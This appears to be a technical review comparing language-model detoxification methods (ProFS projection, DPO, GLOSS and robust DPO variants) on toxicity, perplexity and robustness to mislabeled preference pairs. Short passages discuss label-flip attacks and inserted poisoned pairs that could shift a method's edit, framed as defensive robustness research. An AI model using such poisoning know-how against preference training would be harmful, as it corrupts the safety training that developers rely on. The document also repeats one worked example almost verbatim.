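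ProFS reduces toxicity more than DPO but has a higher perplexity on Wikipedia text, 32.50 against 29.78 at 500 pairs. The gap is smaller on text the models themselves write. When Uppaal's group scored that text with GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, its perplexity was 18.51 for the unedited model, 18.97 after DPO and 19.03 after ProFS.

### Larger models and broader preferences

Uppaal and colleagues also compared the methods on Mistral 7B, OPT 6.7B and GPT-J 6B, open models released between 2021 and 2023. ProFS had 500 pairs and DPO had 2,000. On these models, DPO did not train the full weight matrices but only small low-rank matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GloSS over Toxicity*, list these scores:

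| Model | Unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.425 | 0.364 | 0.304 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 | 0.437 | 0.374 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.465 | 0.453 | 0.435 |

ProFS did better than DPO on all three models, but neither method achieved much on OPT. The table's GPT-2 medium figures for both methods, including the perplexities, match those of Uppaal's group, so Duan and his co-authors seem to have copied the results rather than measured them again.

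To check general ability, Uppaal's group averaged scores on seven question-answering and reasoning tests. Neither method changed the average by much more than a point on any model. Among the drops on individual tests that exceeded measurement error, the largest came from ProFS on Mistral. Accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, fell from 73.95% to 70.96%.

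Uppaal's group also tested both methods on a broader set of preferences. They used 500 pairs of answers from HH-Golden, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, to edit one copy of Mistral 7B and train another with DPO. GPT-4o mini then scored the answers from each copy and the original model for harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail. The edited copy won 78.2% of its comparisons with the original, and the DPO copy won 74.1%.

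This is weak evidence that ProFS is better. The judge never compared the two copies directly, and if each win rate came from 500 comparisons, the gap of 4.1 points would have a standard error of about 2.7. The judge's preferences also don't measure safety. In a related test, a user asked how to build a fake banking site. The edited model replied that he couldn't, then that he could try and would "probably succeed", but would probably get caught. The judge preferred this to the original model's answer.

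### Whether DPO had enough training

Uppaal's group attributes DPO's poor results with few pairs to noise that only a large sample can average out. But DPO may instead have trained too little. It updates the weights after each small batch of pairs, so a small dataset gives few updates per pass, and early stopping may allow only a few passes.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* uses the same dataset, with batches of 4 pairs and a learning rate that rises gradually over the first 150 steps. With these settings, 500 pairs would provide at most 125 updates per pass, so the learning rate would not reach its full value during the first pass. Five pairs would provide one or two updates. Uppaal and colleagues used the default settings of Lee's code, which may differ, but their runs also seem to have been short, since their 150 experiments, some on models with 7 billion parameters, took about nine hours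 on one graphics card, an average of 3.6 minutes each.

The variation between runs, however, supports the noise explanation. With 5 pairs, DPO's average toxicity stayed near 48%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 4.15 points. If DPO had left the model almost unchanged, the runs would have agreed much more closely. It seems to have changed the model in ways that depended on the sample and roughly canceled out on average. Both explanations may be partly right. Training on 500 pairs for as many updates as a full-sized run could separate them.

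DPO lowers toxicity much further in full-sized runs. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium until the held-out loss stopped improving, which took about 6,000 pairs. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* allowed up to five passes through all 24,576 pairs.

| Method and source | Pairs | Scorer | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Reduction | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Uppaal and colleagues | 2,000 | Detoxify | 0.480 | 0.364 | 24% | 0.5% |
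| DPO, Lee and colleagues | about 6,000 | Perspective | 0.453 | 0.208 | 54% | 8% |
| DPO, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* | up to 24,576 | Detoxify | 0.545 | 0.210 | 61% | 7% |
| ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues | 500 | Detoxify | 0.480 | 0.268 | 44% | 9% |

In both full-sized runs, DPO reduced toxicity by a larger fraction than ProFS did and raised perplexity by about as much. DPO's tiny increase in perplexity in the head-to-head experiment therefore seems more a sign that training had not changed the model much than an advantage of the method.

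These comparisons across papers are approximate. Perspective and Detoxify can score the same sentence differently, and even the two groups that used Detoxify on the same 1,199 prompts got different scores for the unedited model, 0.480 and 0.545. The length of the continuations may account for some of this difference. Duan's group scored the first 10 generated tokens, following Uppaal's procedure, while Lee's group and *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* generated 20 tokens per prompt when they measured activations. A longer continuation is more likely to contain an insult. Dividing by the starting score, as the table does, only partly corrects for this, because scores may rise with length at different rates before and after training.

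Even so, measurement alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 24% and 61% with the same scorer and prompts. Mistral 7B shows a similar gap. DPO lowered its toxicity by 14% in the head-to-head comparison, but by 62%, from 0.507 to 0.191, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (or by 56%, if the figure of 0.221 in that paper's appendix is correct). The longer training also raised perplexity by about 28%.

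The claim that ProFS needs less data is better supported than the claim that it detoxifies more. With 50 pairs, ProFS cut GPT-2 medium's toxicity by 36%. DPO did not reach that reduction with 2,000 pairs in Uppaal's experiments, but it exceeded it by about 6,000 pairs in Lee's. Taken at face value, these results imply that DPO needs roughly 40 to 120 times as many pairs as ProFS for the same reduction. The ratio would be smaller if DPO could achieve this by making more passes through a small dataset.

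### A single toxic subspace for all layers

In January 2026, Duan and colleagues published a comparison on six models, including three from the Qwen3 family, mainly to test their own projection method, GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression). GLOSS edits the same kind of matrices as ProFS but deletes the same directions from every layer it edits.

To find these directions, GLOSS ranks the top singular directions from all layers by the share of bad words among their top tokens. It keeps those whose share exceeds the average by a set number of standard deviations, then reduces them to a small subspace using principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of a set of vectors. In the six models, this subspace had 5 to 14 dimensions, out of 2,560 to 5,120.

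GLOSS uses a bad-word list, which ProFS does not, to rule out directions that separate the two sets of texts by topic, but it may also rule out toxic directions that involve no swear words. When Duan's group skipped this ranking step on Qwen3-8B, the toxicity score rose from 0.253 to 0.298 and perplexity rose from 11.38 to 15.24. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left toxicity at 0.462, slightly above the unedited model's 0.452, so GLOSS's effect depends on which directions it deletes.

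Duan's group tested the models on the usual 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual collection with longer texts. They compared DPO, ProFS and GLOSS with supervised safety fine-tuning (SSFT), which trains a model on examples of harmless text. Each cell in the table gives the Detoxify score on RealToxicityPrompts, then the score on PolygloToxicityPrompts.

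| Model | Unedited | SSFT | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.471 / 0.533 | 0.441 / 0.502 | 0.368 / 0.306 | 0.277 / 0.300 | 0.262 / 0.263 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 0.614 | 0.415 / 0.590 | 0.392 / 0.376 | 0.317 / 0.388 | 0.253 / 0.134 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 0.552 | 0.416 / 0.527 | 0.292 / 0.372 | 0.227 / 0.273 | 0.214 / 0.242 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 / 0.481 | 0.429 / 0.463 | 0.367 / 0.354 | 0.374 / 0.327 | 0.283 / 0.298 |
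| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 / 0.643 | 0.368 / 0.507 | 0.275 / 0.293 | 0.296 / 0.183 | 0.245 / 0.161 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 / 0.459 | 0.387 / 0.407 | 0.291 / 0.256 | 0.231 / 0.268 | 0.228 / 0.215 |

GLOSS has the lowest toxicity score of these methods in every comparison. DPO beats ProFS in 4 of the 12 comparisons, a less one-sided result than on GPT-2 medium. SSFT used the same dataset and training setup as DPO but reduced toxicity much less, lowering scores on RealToxicityPrompts by only 5% to 14%. This suggests that much of DPO's effect comes from the contrast with toxic text.

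ProFS damaged the models more than DPO did. It left all six models with higher perplexity than DPO, most clearly Gemma 2 9B, where ProFS raised perplexity from 15.76 to 18.76 and DPO lowered it to 15.16. ProFS output was also less varied than DPO's on all six, by a measure that penalizes repeated phrases. GLOSS had lower perplexity than ProFS on every model. On Qwen3-8B, its perplexity was close to DPO's (11.38 against 11.28) and its toxicity was far lower. Qwen3-8B is therefore the best case for projection in this study, because a greater loss of general ability, at least as measured by perplexity, can't explain the lower toxicity.

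Repetition can also make a toxicity score misleadingly low. In one example from the paper, GLOSS turned an insult from Qwen3-8B into the sentence "I'm not interested in your business", repeated over and over, and the toxicity score fell from 0.963 to 0.012.

The DPO baseline has the same weakness as before. Duan's group trained on 2,000 pairs with LoRA and early stopping, left β at 0.1 and otherwise used default settings, but they adjusted the layers and subspace size for each model when testing ProFS and GLOSS. DPO lowered the toxicity of Llama 3.1 8B by 36%, compared with 43% for GLOSS. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, where the full dataset was available, DPO lowered the same model's toxicity by 51%. But that longer run more than doubled Llama's perplexity, while the shorter one raised it by about 10%. Neither is obviously the right baseline for a projection method. A fairer test would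 train DPO for several lengths and compare the methods at equal perplexity.

The data also appear to contain errors. The 2025 paper reports a score of 0.437 for GPT-J after DPO and the 2026 paper reports 0.367, although the perplexity is 13.96 in both papers and the ProFS figures are the same. With the older score, ProFS would beat DPO on GPT-J. The 2026 paper's token lists for the toxic directions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are also identical to the 2025 paper's lists for OPT 6.7B and Mistral 7B. Different models are very unlikely to produce the same tokens in the same order, so at least one set of lists is probably mislabeled. Differences of one or two hundredths in the benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

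### Small samples and replication on newer models

Projection does not always work with very few pairs. Duan and colleagues also tested GLOSS with smaller samples, and with 50 pairs it lowered toxicity by only 5% to 13% across the six models. On Qwen3-8B, the toxicity score fell from 0.452 to 0.428 with 50 pairs, while perplexity rose from 10.60 to 13.20. The score was 0.326 with 200 pairs and 0.253 with 500. Going from 500 to 2,000 pairs made almost no difference.

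ProFS might do better than GLOSS with 50 pairs on these models, since the two choose their directions differently. But the result is still a reason not to extend the GPT-2 medium curve to newer models. One possible explanation is that these models have wider residual streams and a weaker toxic signal in some layers, either of which could make the right directions harder to find from a small sample.

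Duan's group provides a nearly independent replication of ProFS with 500 pairs. They belong to a different institute from Uppaal's group and ran the method on five models that Uppaal's group had not used, where it lowered RealToxicityPrompts scores by 30% to 52%. They were promoting a competing method, so they had no obvious reason to make ProFS look good. But they used the same training data, the same scorer and much the same DPO setup, so a problem in any of these would not show up in their results.

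*A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) provides much weaker support. For Mistral 7B, it reports a toxicity score of 0.32 after ProFS and 0.31 with its own corrective model. For GPT-4, the scores are 0.35 and 0.34. But ProFS edits a model's weights, and OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so the 0.35 can't have come from ProFS in its original form.

### Inferring a mechanism from scores

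Methods that work very differently inside a model can reduce toxicity to nearly the same level. Besides ProFS, which edits feed-forward weights, Uppaal and colleagues tested Toxification Reversal, which leaves all weights unchanged. It runs each prompt through the model twice, first to find a toxic direction in the outputs of the attention heads and then to steer those outputs away from it. On GPT-2 medium, toxicity was 27.94% with Toxification Reversal and 26.83% with ProFS.

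Self-Examination, a baseline in Duan and colleagues, is an even clearer case because it leaves the model unedited, with all its toxic directions in place. The model checks its own output, tries again up to three times if the output seems harmful, and refuses to answer if the retries fail. On Qwen3-8B, this gave scores of 0.243 and 0.142 on the two prompt sets, almost the same as GLOSS's 0.253 and 0.134.

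Unequal toxicity scores are also poor evidence that the mechanisms differ. DPO lowered GPT-2 medium's toxicity by 24% in one study and by 61% in another, though both used the same loss and the same source of training pairs. A difference in the amount of training can by itself produce a gap that large.

Scores are more useful for testing a specific prediction. If DPO were a noisy way to make the edit that ProFS makes directly, more data should bring its results closer to those of ProFS. They do get closer up to 2,000 pairs, but in the full-sized runs DPO seems to reduce toxicity more than ProFS, whose results barely change after 500 pairs. This pattern fits the view that ProFS deletes a component, which can happen only once, while DPO adds a displacement, which can keep growing. It doesn't refute the claim about a single DPO step, since the full-sized runs took many steps, but it is a reason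 to doubt that full DPO training just produces a less noisy version of the first step's edit.

A low score also doesn't show that projection has removed the model's ability to write toxic words. After Uppaal's group edited Mistral 7B with the toxicity pairs, they asked it about the origin of a common swear word. The model wrote the word several times and gave an etymology. The prompt already contained the word, so the unedited attention layers may have copied it into the answer.

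## Why projection tolerates mislabeled pairs

Uppaal and colleagues also tested both methods with some of the training pairs mislabeled. They took 500 pairs for GPT-2 medium and swapped the toxic and non-toxic texts in up to half of them, an error called a label flip. They ran each method three times at each error rate.

| Labels flipped | DPO toxicity (%) | ProFS toxicity (%) | DPO perplexity | ProFS perplexity |
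|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.61 | 26.83 | 29.78 | 32.50 |
| 10% | 42.08 | 26.50 | 29.58 | 32.19 |
| 20% | 44.61 | 26.71 | 29.70 | 32.14 |
| 30% | 45.84 | 26.81 | 29.73 | 32.06 |
| 40% | 47.98 | 27.31 | 29.84 | 31.97 |
| 50% | 51.40 | 28.15 | 29.95 | 31.96 |

The unedited model's toxicity score is 48.00%, so DPO did not reduce toxicity with 40% of the labels flipped, and increased it with 50% flipped. With ProFS, toxicity rose by only 1.3 points over the whole range of flip rates, about the size of the variation between runs.

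### A flip leaves the decomposition unchanged

If tᵢ is the difference between the toxic and non-toxic vectors of pair i, flipping that pair's label changes it to −tᵢ. The directions that ProFS deletes are the top right singular vectors of the centered matrix T, which are also the top eigenvectors of

TᵀT = Q (Σ tᵢtᵢᵀ) Q, with Q = I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²

The labels affect the sum only through the products tᵢtᵢᵀ, and (−tᵢ)(−tᵢ)ᵀ = tᵢtᵢᵀ. For a fixed μ, flipping a label therefore changes neither the sum nor its eigenvectors, and ProFS deletes the same subspace. The singular values also stay the same, so flips don't affect the estimate of how many directions stand out from noise. This holds even if an attacker chooses which labels to flip.

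Take two pairs whose differences are t₁ = (2, 0.1) and t₂ = (1.8, −0.1), with toxicity along the first axis. Leaving out the centering step, and writing each matrix row by row, the sum is

[4.00, 0.20; 0.20, 0.01] + [3.24, −0.18; −0.18, 0.01] = [7.24, 0.02; 0.02, 0.02]

Suppose two pairs have difference vectors t₁ = (2, 0.1) and t₂ = (1.8, −0.1), where the first axis is the toxic one. The top eigenvector of t₁t₁ᵀ + t₂t₂ᵀ is within a fifth of a degree of that axis. Mislabeling the second pair flips t₂ to (−1.8, 0.1), which leaves the matrix and its top eigenvector unchanged. But the mean difference shrinks from (1.9, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), which is 45 degrees away from the toxic axis. Projecting out this mean instead would turn t₁ into (0.95, −0.95), leaving nearly half of its toxic component.

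So the tolerance comes from the decomposition, and projection alone would not provide it. The earlier example with 500 pairs and 1,024 dimensions shows the same contrast at a more realistic size. The top singular vector stays about 41 degrees from the true direction at every flip rate. The average difference is closer when no labels are flipped, at 36 degrees, but is about 42 degrees off with 10% flipped and about 74 with 40%.

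Other ways of detoxifying a model without training it lack this tolerance. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the positive and negative prompts in Toxification Reversal, toxicity rose from 27.94% to 54.86%, because the method then steered the model toward toxic text.

### What the centering step adds

The proof holds μ fixed, but ProFS computes μ by averaging the texts labeled non-toxic. When a fraction p of the labels is wrong, some of those texts are toxic, and the average becomes roughly

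(1 − p)μ_non + pμ_tox = μ_non + p(μ_tox − μ_non)

The extra term points along the average toxic difference. Centering keeps the edit from removing the direction of μ, so it now also preserves a small part of the toxic subspace. The edit should therefore weaken slightly as p, the share of mislabeled pairs, grows.

In GPT-2 medium the effect is small because the two means are almost parallel. Between 0% and 50% flips in the table, ProFS's toxicity rose a little and its perplexity fell a little, which is consistent with a slightly weaker edit. Both changes are too small, over three runs, to confirm this explanation. Uppaal's group checked the overlap of the means only in GPT-2 medium, and the flip experiment covers only that model. The rest of the proof applies to any model, but the size of this effect could differ in others.

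### What flips do to DPO

For DPO, let g be the gradient of log π(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x) for a correctly labeled pair. At the first step every margin is zero, so the pair contributes −(β/2)g to the gradient of the loss. A flip exchanges y₊ and y₋ and reverses the sign. If each label is wrong with probability p, the expected contribution is

−(β/2)[(1 − p)g − pg] = −(1 − 2p)(β/2)g

Randomly flipping the labels of a fraction p of the pairs therefore multiplies the expected first gradient by 1 − 2p. The factor is 0.8 with 10% flips, 0.2 with 40% and zero with 50%. This result holds for the whole network and does not depend on the simplified linear model used to derive ProFS.

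The factor 1 − 2p understates the damage on its own. With 10% flips, the expected gradient shrinks by a fifth, but DPO lost 43% of its toxicity reduction. Flips shrink the average gradient but not the individual gradients, so the signal weakens while the variation between pairs stays as large as before. Averaging over N pairs reduces that variation by a factor of √N, so restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio takes 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many pairs.

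Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find the same dependence on p for a family of losses that includes DPO's. In their analysis, the number of samples needed grows at least this fast when the two kinds of data are poorly separated.

By this rule, 500 pairs with 30% of them flipped are equivalent to about 80 clean pairs, and with 40% flipped, to about 20. Toxicity after DPO was 45.84% with 30% flipped, close to the 46.12% for 100 clean pairs in the sample-size experiment. With 40% flipped it was 47.98%, close to the 47.52% for 20 clean pairs. The agreement may be partly luck, because the runs differed in their number of weight updates and the scores for 20 clean pairs varied by about 4 points.

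The rule does not explain the last row of the table. With half the labels flipped, the expected first step is zero, so toxicity should stay near 48%, but it rose to 51.40%, with a standard deviation of only 0.56. One possible reason is that random increases and decreases don't cancel in the output. If training halves the probability of a swear word in some contexts and doubles it in as many others, a word that started at 1% ends up at 0.5% or 2%, an average of 1.25%.

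### An axis without a preferred end

ProFS finds an axis along which the two sets of texts differ, but the decomposition does not identify which end is unwanted. If someone flipped every label, ProFS would delete nearly the same subspace, differing slightly because μ would be computed on the toxic texts. Uppaal and colleagues note that flipping all the labels returns ProFS to its original behavior, so they treat flipping 50% of them as its hardest case. In DPO, flipping every label would reverse the sign of the first gradient, and training would make the model more toxic.

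This counts against reading ProFS as a denoised DPO step. The expected DPO step vanishes when half the pairs are flipped and reverses when more are, but the ProFS edit does neither. At best, ProFS estimates the line along which a DPO step would move the weights. The labels determine which way DPO moves along that line, while the direction in ProFS comes from the decision to delete whatever the decomposition finds.

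Deleting the axis is reasonable for toxicity, because a model prompted with the openings of abusive sentences mostly errs toward the toxic end. It is less obviously right for a preference like "give more detail", because deleting the axis between brief and detailed answers would remove a model's tendency toward either without making its answers longer.

### Errors that the proof does not cover

The flip experiment added a kind of error that is probably rare in the shared dataset. Because PPLM generated the toxic half, a more likely error is a pair in which neither text is toxic, like the one about netball associations. Such pairs were presumably present at every error rate in the experiment, including 0%.

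A pair like this still adds its own ttᵀ to the sum. Suppose a third pair has no toxic difference but a large difference in topic, t₃ = (0, 3). The sum from the earlier example becomes

[7.24, 0.02; 0.02, 9.02]

Its top eigenvector is now almost exactly the second axis. An edit with k = 1 would remove the topic and leave the toxicity, even though two of the three pairs are fine. The mean difference, about (1.27, 1), would still point more toward toxicity than the topic. The decomposition is more sensitive than the mean here because it weights each pair by the square of its difference, so one large irrelevant difference can outweigh several moderate relevant ones.

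Squaring the differences between paired texts protects ProFS from flipped labels, but it also makes topic differences harder to remove. Opposite differences along a topic axis cancel in an average, but their squares add up and look like a strong signal. Pairs of nearly identical texts do little harm to ProFS because squaring makes their small differences count even less.

Studies of preference data seldom separate these errors. According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found noise levels of 20% to 40%, but its definition of noise includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones. *PORT* (2026) gives the same range for labeling errors. *RE-PO* lists causes including inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or adversarial feedback, which may not all produce clean reversals. The proof covers only reversals, and these figures don't show how many of the errors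 are reversals.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who can reverse labels or insert poisoned pairs. Reversing labels has almost no effect on ProFS, but inserted pairs could shift its subspace, especially if the differences within those pairs are large.

### Noise-robust versions of DPO

DPO's standard loss could be why it performs poorly under label noise, in which case a better loss would fix the problem. Two early remedies use an estimate of the flip rate p and compute the DPO loss twice for each pair, once with the observed label (L) and once with the label reversed (L′).

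| Method | Loss for one pair | Weight on the pair's gradient at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | L | 1/2 |
| Conservative DPO (cDPO) | (1 − p)L + pL′ | (1 − 2p)/2 |
| Robust DPO (rDPO) | [(1 − p)L − pL′] / (1 − 2p) | 1/[2(1 − 2p)] |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced rDPO and proved that its expected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones. Let L and L′ now be the losses under the correct label and its reverse. With probability 1 − p the observed label is correct and the numerator is (1 − p)L − pL′. With probability p the label is flipped and the numerator is (1 − p)L′ − pL. The L′ terms cancel in the average, leaving (1 − 2p)L, and dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2p, gives L.

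Conservative DPO (cDPO) adds to the effect of noisy labels instead of correcting for it. When ordinary DPO trains on pairs with a flip rate of p and doesn't memorize individual pairs, the average push on a correctly oriented margin m is proportional to s(−m) − p, where s is the logistic function. The push reaches zero at m = log((1 − p)/p), so noise gives DPO a stopping point that it lacks on clean data. The cDPO loss creates the same stopping point by softening the labels, to prevent overconfidence. If the labels are already noisy, this softens them a second time. With 40% of pairs flipped and cDPO set to assume a 40% flip rate, the average effect is the same as training ordinary DPO with 48% flipped.

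Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on movie reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 pairs, trained GPT-2 large on them to write positive reviews, and scored the output with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and rDPO 0.99, which matched DPO trained on clean data. Ordinary DPO still did fairly well here, although it achieved nothing on toxicity at the same flip rate. This fits the sample-size rule, since the noisy data were equivalent to about 400 clean pairs here and only 20 in the toxicity test.

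They also trained on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, whose true error rate they did not know. With p set to 0.1, rDPO improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

rDPO cannot recover the information lost to flipped labels. At the first step it is DPO with a larger gradient, five times as large when 40% of the labels are flipped, and it amplifies the noise as much as the signal. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO at a flip rate of p needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many noisy pairs as DPO would need clean ones. The flip rate must be below one half, where the denominator is zero.

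Any method that learns a direction from flipped labels has a similar limit. A dataset that prefers clean text with 30% of its labels flipped is identical to one that prefers toxic text with 70% flipped. A method can tell them apart only by assuming that most labels are right or by using outside information. ProFS works with 50% of labels flipped because it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

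When fewer than 50% of the labels are flipped, ordinary DPO can also tolerate the errors better than the toxicity experiment suggests. Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on statements expressing particular attitudes and measured how often it ranked new pairs correctly. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for an attitude whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's last layer than for one whose examples were closer together. For both attitudes, accuracy fell to chance at 50%. Ranking a pair correctly only requires a margin above zero, while lowering the toxicity score requires large changes in probabilities. A gradient shrunk to a fifth of its size can therefore be enough to rank pairs correctly but not enough to lower the toxicity score.

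Later methods mostly avoid assuming one error rate for all pairs. Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs that seem unreliable. ROPO alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering out suspicious pairs. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), PerpCorrect detects and corrects wrong labels by comparing how well a model predicts the two texts in a pair. That paper's own method learns a weight for each pair during training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* counters deliberately flipped labels by removing or downweighting the pairs with the greatest influence on training.

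These remedies can lower performance when the data is clean. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares DPO, Dr. DPO and a new variant, DPO-PRO, on a task that turns health workers' instructions into reward functions. On clean data, ordinary DPO scored highest at 55.0, followed by Dr. DPO at 40.0 and DPO-PRO at 35.3. With noise added, DPO-PRO scored highest at 63.9, followed by Dr. DPO at 54.8 and ordinary DPO at 45.0.

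The pattern of the errors matters as well. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped labels according to the length of the answers, creating a false preference for short ones. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. The paper's method, GAPO, gives less weight to a pair if a small change to the model's parameters would greatly reduce its margin, and its performance declined more gradually. Random flips still hurt GAPO. On Mistral 7B, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fell from 35.7% with the original labels to 27.8% with 20% of them flipped at random. Dr. DPO reached 27.4% on the same flipped data.

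*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) goes further and lets training reverse a label. For each pair, it compares the current margin with the recent average to estimate whether the label is correct, flipped or uninformative, then mixes three losses according to that estimate. The loss for uninformative pairs keeps the margin small, which addresses some of the errors that the invariance proof for ProFS leaves out. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. Because PLC-DPO uses the model's developing preferences as evidence about the labels, it still depends on most labels being right.

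None of this work seems to compare its methods with projection. The baselines in *PLC-DPO* are all training methods, including cDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO, ROPO and RE-PO, and Uppaal and colleagues tested only ordinary DPO on flipped pairs. A robust loss would probably not have closed the gap in their experiment, because DPO reduced toxicity only to 37.61% on 500 correctly labeled pairs, while ProFS reduced it to 28.15% with half of the labels wrong. The outcome is harder to predict on the full dataset of 24,576 pairs. With 40% of its labels flipped, that dataset would still be equivalent to nearly 1,000 clean pairs under the sample-size rule, and with 10% flipped, to more than 15,000.

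## Measured overlap between DPO updates and the projected subspace

Uppaal and colleagues also measured how much of DPO's first step falls along the directions that ProFS deletes. For each layer's value matrix, they computed the gradient G of the DPO loss at the first training step, using 8, 32 or 128 pairs. They then compared it with P, the projection onto the toxic subspace that ProFS finds for that layer:

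overlap = ‖PG‖ / ‖G‖

Here ‖G‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of G. The overlap is 1 if the whole gradient lies in the toxic subspace and 0 if none of it does. The baseline is the average overlap over 10 draws when G is replaced with a matrix of independent random numbers. Such a matrix spreads its squared norm evenly over the D dimensions of the residual stream, so a subspace of k dimensions contains about k/D of it, and the overlap is about √(k/D). For GPT-2 medium, with k = 2 and D = 1,024, that is 0.044.

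They describe the gradient and the toxic subspace as "substantially correlated". The overlap was stronger in later layers and grew with the number of preference pairs. Unlike the derivation, this test uses the gradient of the real network, so it is better evidence for the denoising claim.

### From a ratio to a share of the gradient

The ratio compares norms, which makes the overlap look larger than it is as a share of the gradient. Only the squared norms of the parts inside and outside the subspace add up to the gradient's total. If the ratio is 0.3, the part outside the subspace still has 95% of the gradient's norm.

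| Overlap ratio | Squared norm inside the subspace | Squared norm outside | Share inside, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.044 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 9% | 91% | 46 times |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 128 times |
| 0.71 | 50% | 50% | 256 times |

A gradient can therefore overlap with the toxic subspace far more than chance would predict even though most of it lies outside that subspace. At any ratio below 0.71, more than half of the squared norm is outside. The ratio does not show whether that remainder is noise, as the word "denoised" implies. One could test this by taking two small steps from the original weights, one along PG and one along the rest of the gradient, and comparing how much each lowers toxicity.

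The random baseline is also easy to exceed. For a matrix of this size, the ratio varies by only about 1% between draws, so any visible excess over 0.044 is statistically significant. But a gradient from pairs that differ only in topic might also exceed 0.044, because real gradients are built largely from the output vectors of tokens, which have directions in common, and so do not spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions. That gradient would be a more informative baseline. If the same toxic pairs were used to compute both P and G, features peculiar to those pairs would raise the overlap further.

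The two methods could change the weights differently even if the overlap were 1. The ratio doesn't depend on sign, so flipping every label, which turns G into −G, leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on which neurons change. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose value vectors have toxic components of 3 and −1. ProFS changes these components by −3 and +1. Suppose also that a DPO step lowers the toxic output on a text where only the second neuron is active, so it changes the components by 0 and −1. Both changes lie entirely in the toxic subspace, but the cosine between them is −0.32. ProFS brings the second neuron's toxic component to zero, while DPO moves it further from zero. The cosine between the full DPO step and −PW would capture this difference.

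### Why the overlap grows with depth and sample size

P multiplies G from the left, so the test concerns the output side of the gradient. It therefore applies to the rebuilt derivation, in which a text contributes δmᵀ at each position, but not to the original, in which the toxic directions are on the input side.

While the two texts of a pair still share a context, their δ terms in the last layer combine to e₊ − e₋, the difference between the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Jafari and colleagues derive the same direction for the gradient with respect to the final hidden state.

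Further down, the layers above alter this direction. Each layer adds some function F(h) to its input h, so δ passes down from one layer to the one below as

δ_below = (I + J)ᵀ δ_above

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. This leaves out the influence of one token on later ones through attention. The identity matrix I passes the output vectors down unchanged, and J mixes in other directions that depend on the text. In a 24-layer model, the output side of layer 23's gradient has gone through one such factor and that of layer 11 through thirteen. It is thus closest to e₊ − e₋ at the top.

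The toxic subspace probably also approaches the output vectors of swear words in the upper layers. ProFS computes the subspace from the residual stream at the last token, which in those layers is close to the form that determines the next token. Toxic text makes further toxic words more likely, so the difference between the vectors for toxic and non-toxic text should point increasingly toward the output vectors of swear words.

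This argument is not specific to toxicity. Pairs contrasting British with American spelling should also produce gradients and singular vectors that converge near the output. Uppaal's group takes the stronger overlap in later layers as a further reason to edit only those layers, and the overlap supports that choice. It is weaker evidence for a common mechanism, because two methods that both start from differences in vocabulary would show the same pattern.

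The ProFS paper interprets the growth in overlap with sample size as DPO averaging out noise. That is reasonable, but averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. Suppose the consistent part of the gradient has a fifth of its squared norm in the toxic subspace, and each pair adds evenly spread noise with 50 times the squared norm of that consistent part. The expected overlap, as a ratio of norms, is then about 0.17 with 8 pairs, 0.28 with 32 and 0.38 with 128, and it levels off at 0.45. For DPO to converge on the ProFS edit, the overlap would have to approach 1 as pairs accumulate. An increase between 8 and 128 pairs is consistent with either approaching 1 or leveling off below it.

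### Layer-by-layer effects on token probabilities

A second experiment in the same paper compares ProFS with full DPO training instead of DPO's first step. Uppaal and colleagues replaced layers 11 through L of the original GPT-2 medium with those of a DPO-trained model, for each L from 11 to 24. They applied the ProFS edit to the same ranges of layers. For each range, they recorded the change in probability of the most affected tokens.

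Both methods made toxic tokens less likely and frequent tokens more likely. Each additional layer contributed to these effects, although with ProFS the later layers had stronger effects. The effect of changing several layers together was almost the same as the sum of the effects of changing each one alone.

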